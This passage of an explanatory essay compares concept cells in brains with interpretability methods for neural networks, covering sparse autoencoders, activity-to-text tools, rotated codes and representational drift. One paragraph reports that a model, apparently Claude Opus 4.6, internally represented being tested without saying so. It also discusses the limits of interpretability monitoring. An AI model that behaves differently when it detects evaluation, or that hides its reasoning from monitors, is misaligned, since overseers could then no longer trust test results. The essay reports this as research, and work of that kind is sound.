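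The same team also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of their directions at or near random starting values. One common score measures how well a language model can use a latent's written description to predict when it will be active. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90, which resembles Bolukbasi's result for random directions. A stricter test, though, distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones by measuring whether changing a few latents would change the model's answers in a particular way.

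The penalty on active latents can itself make a label wrong. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. The autoencoder incurs a smaller penalty if the latent for "short" also supplies the "begins with S" part of the activity, because it can then rebuild the activity just as well with one active latent instead of two. The examples that activate the first latent most would not reveal this exception.

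There may also be no single correct list of latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a first one and partly broke them down into simpler ones. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, an ordinary decoder usually works better than an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, and the ordinary decoder performed better on average in every case. The main advantage of autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for.

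### Whether the units needed unpacking

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who described CLIP's multimodal units, now thinks he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the company Goodfire, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

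He argues that most units that look polysemantic developed by extending an old response to something related. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The unit's history during training explains this combination, which would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the trained unit. He also retrained an early image network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, improving its architecture but keeping the same size and training data. He found 99–100% of the units in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

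The 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. A unit for Donald Trump also responds weakly to his supporters' hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages. Treating each unit's responses as one concept or several is partly a matter of choice, as it is for a neuron that responds to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. Looking only at strong activity also risks the illusion that Bolukbasi's team found.

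Goodfire has some evidence that weak activity matters little. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, summarises a companion study in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That makes labels based on strong activity more reasonable for typical text, but it doesn't show that they will hold for rare inputs, which contribute little to an average. The reply also points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies can check whether the findings apply to their unpublished designs.

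If Cammarata is right, many of these units are more readable than researchers expected from the theory of superposition, and autoencoders may sometimes split units that already had good labels. But his estimates are preliminary, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Superposition is also proven to be possible in small networks, even if large ones use it less than researchers had assumed.

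### Translating activity into words

Researchers can also read a network without separating it into parts. The Jacobian lens, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, calculates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the chance that a language model produces each word in its vocabulary, now or later. It averages these effects over many texts to get one direction per word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picks out the intermediate ideas a model uses in reasoning.

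Shi and colleagues report an experiment with the original lens showing that explaining most of a network's activity isn't the same as explaining its behaviour. The part of a concept's activity that the lens could describe with a few words accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When Anthropic's researchers swapped this part for the matching part of another concept's activity, the other concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped everything else.

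A newer method describes a language model's activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn a pattern of activity into a written description and a second copy to turn the description back into the activity. The score improves as the rebuilt pattern gets closer to the original. When the team examined the model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which its activity represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported the finding.

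This method comes close to reading without labels, because the observer doesn't have to name any variables beforehand. But training rewards descriptions for carrying enough information to rebuild the activity, not directly for being true. A fluent description can therefore be wrong, so the team had to check important ones by other means.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proven difficult, while translating activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,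 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Both teams had complete access to the networks they studied, so missing recordings did not cause the difficulty of giving a full account.

### Using these methods on recordings

Applying sparse autoencoders to neurons would require far more data than patients can provide. Researchers often train an autoencoder on an artificial network's responses to about 500 million words or pieces of words, and the network responds identically each time it receives the same text. Yan and Hayden's patients heard only a few thousand words, and their neurons' responses varied from moment to moment. With so little data, an autoencoder could easily produce features that reflect only noise.

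One way around this is to apply the autoencoder to an artificial network that has learned from many recordings. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) that did this with clinical recordings. Lehn-Schiøler's group looked for latents linked to clinical concepts, changed those latents and checked whether other information stayed the same. They could change some concepts separately, but they could not suppress age or disease alone because the two were too entangled. The latents describe the artificial network's summary of each recording and are not labels for a patient's neurons.

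Text descriptions of brain activity are also harder to produce because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with copies of the network they wanted to read, which could already produce language. Nobody can copy a patient's hippocampus and train the copy to describe the original's activity.

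## Whether matching behaviour makes a human-like learner readable

Suppose engineers build an artificial learner that sorts, names and infers things as people do, and so passes every behavioural test for having our concepts. They could not work out from its behaviour alone what any of its units represents, as the example of codes A and B showed.

### Turning a code without changing its output

Let r be the list of firing rates in a population and W the weights that the next stage uses to read them, so that the output is Wr. A rotation Q turns all the activity patterns together and keeps the distances between them the same. If the weights turn to match, the output is

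(WQᵀ)(Qr) = W(QᵀQ)r = Wr,

because Qᵀ undoes the turn. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) uses a two-layer network without nonlinear steps to raise the same doubt about whether single units are special.

In code A, from the example of keys and borders, one neuron fired at 10 spikes per second for a key and the other did so for a red border. Turning this code by 45° gives

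new neuron 1 = 0.71 × (old neuron 1 − old neuron 2)

new neuron 2 = 0.71 × (old neuron 1 + old neuron 2).

| Picture and border | Old neurons 1 and 2 | New neurons 1 and 2 | Output for "key" | Output for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, blue | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, blue | 10, 0 | 7.1, 7.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Cup, red | 0, 10 | −7.1, 7.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Key, red | 10, 10 | 0, 14.1 | 10 | 10 |

The next stage adds the new neurons' rates to get "key" and subtracts the first rate from the second to get "red", multiplying each result by 0.71. Both neurons now carry both concepts, but the outputs are the same as before in every condition, so the animal would press the same levers.

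This means nobody can infer labels for single neurons from behaviour. Decoding is still possible, as it was in code B. If a learner's choices depend on a weighted sum of its activity that tracks "key", those weights are a decoder for "key".

### What a rotation costs

Real neurons limit this kind of rotation because their firing rates can't be negative, and new neuron 1 would have to fire −7.1 times per second for a cup with a red border. Adding a baseline of 7.1 to all its rates solves this, and the next stage can subtract the baseline. Apart from the scale and order of the neurons, the result is code B, whose neurons had no correct labels.

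The baseline uses extra energy. Averaged over the four conditions, the original pair fires 10 spikes per second in total and the turned pair fires 14.1. Code B's total is only 10 because its four patterns are closer together, which leaves less room for noise.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that the world varies in several independent factors, each with variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline, and can't fall below zero. The total variance of the firing is fixed at C, so the population can't save energy by falling silent. If Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j, the lowest possible energy (the average sum of squared rates) is

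(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|,

where the sum runs over every neuron and every ordered pair of different factors k and l. The first part is the same for all codes. The second is zero only if each neuron follows at most one factor. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 on two factors needs a baseline of 1.4a, while a neuron with the same variance that follows one factor needs only a.

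In simulations, networks under these constraints developed units that each represented a single factor, and removing any one constraint left the units mixed. When the inputs scrambled the factors nonlinearly, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later layers separated the factors. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the same constraints lead separate neurons to represent separate categories, which could explain concept cells. On their account, the brain needs such neurons only for concepts that other neurons read out explicitly.

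A correction to the paper limits the theorem to codes in which firing is a linear function of the factors, and gives a counterexample with four neurons. One neuron fires when the sum of two factors is above zero, and another fires when it is below zero. The other two do the same for the difference. No neuron needs a baseline, every neuron has mixed selectivity, and the code uses half the energy of the best linear code. Opposed pairs that each followed a single factor would use exactly the same energy, so in this example saving energy gives no reason to prefer neurons with simple labels.

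### Combinations that never occur

The factors in the theorem are independent, but factors in the world are often correlated. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that correlation matters less for modularity than whether the extremes of two variables ever occur together.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables each run from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. Two neurons that follow one variable each need baselines of 1, and the squared baselines add up to 2. A single neuron that adds the variables needs a baseline of 2 if both can reach −1 at once, which gives a squared baseline of 4. The rest of the energy is the same either way, so separate neurons use less. But if the variables are never both low together and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared baseline is only 1.44, and mixing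 uses less energy. In one of the team's tests, removing a single data point from a corner of the range switched the best code from separate to mixed.

Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rodents that fire at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment, rewards sometimes appeared at random places and sometimes at particular ones, so every combination of position and reward was possible. The grid cells continued to represent position alone. In the other, the possible reward sites stayed fixed for the whole day, and the grid patterns warped towards them. Similarly, units in simulated networks became mixed only when every simulated room had fixed reward sites.

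If this theory extends to larger learners, how readable a learner's units are depends partly on which combinations of things it has seen. Two learners could answer every test question identically and still have different kinds of units because one had never seen, for example, a cup with a red border.

The theory also shows how an observer can mistake a pure neuron for a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to keep track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its units followed one object. They then analysed the units as if they knew about only two of the objects. Units that followed only the third object appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two, and recording every unit would not have prevented this mistake.

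### Preferred axes in brains and networks

If real systems could rotate their codes without any disadvantage, a neuron in one brain would resemble single neurons in another no more than it resembled random mixtures of them. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several kinds of brain data and with artificial networks trained on images and sounds. The single-neuron axes matched between individuals, between networks with different designs and goals, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. The paper also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than others.

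This result considerably limits the rotation argument. Many codes could produce the same behaviour, but learners with similar constraints and experience may settle on similar ones. The similarity doesn't require human priorities. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that networks contain units selective for particular classes of picture, even though the networks have no information about what those classes mean to people. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that shared axes emerge because of the constraints of the task.

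For language, the agreement between units is weaker. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the test of Khosla's group to 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences, and repeated this after rotating one model's activity at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher with the original units in all 12 comparisons.

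They found the same pattern when they compared the models with brain scans of people reading sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They also looked for the best possible rotation. In every model, it matched other models, brain responses and linguistic properties better than the original units did. In vision and hearing, the original axes come much closer to the best possible ones. A human-like learner might therefore have more readable units for what it sees than for what it reads.

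Much of the preference for certain axes develops during training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, the advantage of the original units averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 afterwards.

Shared axes still don't guarantee readable units. De Varda and colleagues separate whether an axis recurs in different systems from whether it matches something people can interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that features often fail to line up with units even when a network's design encourages it. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that a high overall match can also mislead, because two brains, or a brain and a network, could look closely aligned when they share only some features that both represent especially strongly.

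### Two monkeys with the same score

The evidence so far concerns single units, but behaviour may not determine population geometry either. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) compared two monkeys that performed the same task equally accurately. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two targets. A vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square was the cue to stay with its previous choice, and a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square was the cue to shift to the other target.

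The team analysed 205 neurons from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of one monkey and 188 from the other. While the cue was on the screen, a readout for its shape generalised to new conditions in the first monkey. The rule (stay or shift) could be decoded, but its readout did not generalise. In the second monkey, the readout for the rule generalised best, while the shape could not be decoded reliably. The first monkey seemed to group the cues by how they looked, and the second by what they meant. After the cue disappeared, the readout for the rule generalised in the first monkey too.

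These differences led the team to look again at the monkeys' behaviour, and they found that the patterns of reaction times also differed in a way that matched the geometry. Artificial networks trained on the task showed the same two patterns. Those that reached the required accuracy quickly resembled the first monkey, and those that took longer resembled the second.

Two monkeys are too few to show how common such differences are. Recording sites could have contributed, since some of the first monkey's neurons came from a region the team did not sample in the second, but decoding gave similar results when the team used only the matching region. The monkeys were equally accurate despite their different codes, but a finer measure of behaviour reflected the difference. A learner that matched people in its reaction times and errors as well as its answers would therefore probably share more of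 their geometry. It could still use a rotated code, since a full rotation of activity and weights leaves answers, reaction times and errors unchanged.

### Codes that change while behaviour stays

The neural code can also change within one animal while its behaviour stays the same. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained mice to start each trial by poking their noses into one hole, then choose between two others, one of which was more likely to give a reward. The better hole switched from time to time. Each new problem kept these rules but moved some of the holes.

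Many of the 556 neurons in medial prefrontal cortex kept their roles across problems. One, for example, fired at the starting hole wherever it was. The 345 neurons in the hippocampus were more likely to change. Some fired at a particular hole whatever its role, while others fired there in one problem but not in the next. The mice had stopped improving from problem to problem by the time of these recordings, so learning the rules doesn't explain the changes. A label such as "starting the trial" would have carried over to new problems much better in prefrontal cortex than in the hippocampus. Research on concept cells and mixed prefrontal neurons might lead one to expect the opposite.

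In representational drift, neurons' responses change over days or weeks although the task and the animal's performance stay the same. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues followed neurons for a month while mice steadily performed a virtual navigation task. On any one day, most cells had a stable relationship to the task, but over weeks different neurons came to carry the information. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover and colleagues report that a linear readout trained on the first day to identify smells was close to chance after 32 days.

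Drift could be like a slow rotation, with the next stage continually adjusting its weights to match, or it could occur mainly in directions that don't affect the next stage. Either way, a label that was correct when it was assigned may not stay correct. Some human concept cells kept their preferences overnight, but nobody has followed enough of them for long enough to rule out drift over months. Engineers can stop drift in an artificial learner by freezing its weights. If it keeps learning after they label its units, they may have to check the labels again.

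### Byrnes and the unlabelled world model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a brain-like AI to be hard to read. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that the cortex, hippocampus and several other parts of the brain learn almost everything they know within a lifetime. Engineers who copied this design would write the learning algorithm but not the concepts. The system would learn a huge model of the world built from unlabelled patterns, each of which gets its meaning from its connections to other patterns and to the senses.

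His best argument is that the brain has the same problem reading its own cortex. Genes can build circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem for hunger, fear or affection, but they can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent a particular friend, so these older circuits must learn which cortical activity to respond to. If genes can't label cortical neurons in advance, an engineer who copies the cortex's learning rules has no reason to expect labels either.

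A recent computer model shows how concepts could be present in such a system and still be hard to find. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, represent the neocortex with a language model and the hippocampus with a separate memory store. The store keeps the gist of each event as a list of numbers, along with any details the language model would not have predicted, and the language model expands these into a full memory. They propose that this explains why the hippocampus contains conceptual codes. But only the network that expands the gist can interpret it, so a conceptual code of this kind need not contain a unit for each concept.

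Byrnes sees some hope for labelling. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), he considers finding a concept such as "human flourishing" by presenting the phrase to the system and noting which parts of its model become active. Experimenters find concept cells in much the same way, so his method would have the same sampling problem.

### Wentworth and natural abstractions

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect that a learner will at least share our concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that most things affect distant parts of the world only through a small summary of their details. For example, the pressure of a gas matters to someone across the room, but the position of each molecule doesn't. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learner will discover roughly the same summaries, and human concepts are mostly such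 summaries.

Wentworth and David Lorell later stated conditions under which two learners must agree. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of one person, taken on different days. A variable Λ *mediates* between them if they share no further information once Λ is known. A variable Λ′ is *redundant* if either photograph alone is enough to work it out. The person's identity comes close to meeting both conditions.

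Suppose one learner has a mediating variable Λ, which makes the two photographs independent once it is known, and another has a redundant variable Λ′, which can be worked out from either photograph. If Λ′ could still vary once Λ was known, the photographs would have something else in common and wouldn't be independent. So Λ determines Λ′. If each learner's variable meets both conditions, each determines the other. The exact conditions rarely hold, but Wentworth and Lorell also have versions of the result for approximate conditions.

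The proof applies much better to a person's identity than to the full range of things a concept cell may respond to. Different photographs of Leslie Nielsen share his identity, but only someone who knows the film *Airplane!* has a reason to link him with the inside of an aircraft. The proof also shows only that one variable can be worked out from the other, not that a linear readout could do this or that any single unit carries the variable.

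Neither view makes a sharp prediction about single neurons, but each suggests what observers should find:

| | Byrnes's unlabelled world model | Wentworth's natural abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept cells | Learning may produce them, but observers must present an item to find its cell | Different learners should represent the same people and objects, in single cells or in populations |
| Mixed neurons | They should appear wherever learning makes a mixture useful | They are no problem if the population still carries the shared concepts |
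| Evidence against the view | Observers can name most units without testing them on known items | Learners that behave alike turn out not to share the variables behind their behaviour |

The two views are compatible, because Byrnes asks whether the patterns have labels and Wentworth asks whether they correspond to things we have words for. If Wentworth is right, observers of a brain-like learner would know roughly which concepts to look for, but would still have to find them. They would have less help with concepts that depend on one learner's history or that humans have never needed.

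### What full access adds

Designers of an artificial learner could avoid many of the problems that neuroscientists face. They could show many copies of a network pictures of 10,000 things at once and record every unit, which would largely solve the sampling problem for those things. They could also switch on one unit at a time, which electrical stimulation of face-selective cortex can't do. And they could retrain the network from a different starting point to see whether the same axes return.

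They could even make the learner more readable. Whittington and colleagues kept the activity of units in a β-VAE, the kind of network used earlier to find axes in faces, from going below zero. The units then lined up better with the six known factors in a set of pictures. Designers could also search the training data for combinations that never occur, because Dorrell and colleagues expect mixing there.

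None of this supplies a label for a concept that nobody has thought to test. Suppose a learner responds to keys and borders but also tracks who is asking the question, and the designers always ask the questions. They would have every number in the network but no reason to suspect that some of the activity concerned them. If several people asked the questions, the activity would vary even when the picture and border stayed the same. That variation could be mistaken for noise in a brain, but in a network that gives identical responses to identical inputs, it must come from a difference between the inputs. The designers would then at least know that their labels were incomplete.

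Finding the missing variable could still be difficult. The designers could start with the largest unexplained differences in activity, but *Representation Biases* warns that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and that a feature's strength is not always a good guide to its importance. Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of activity can suggest candidates that nobody had named. The designers would then have to vary each candidate and check whether the activity changed with it.
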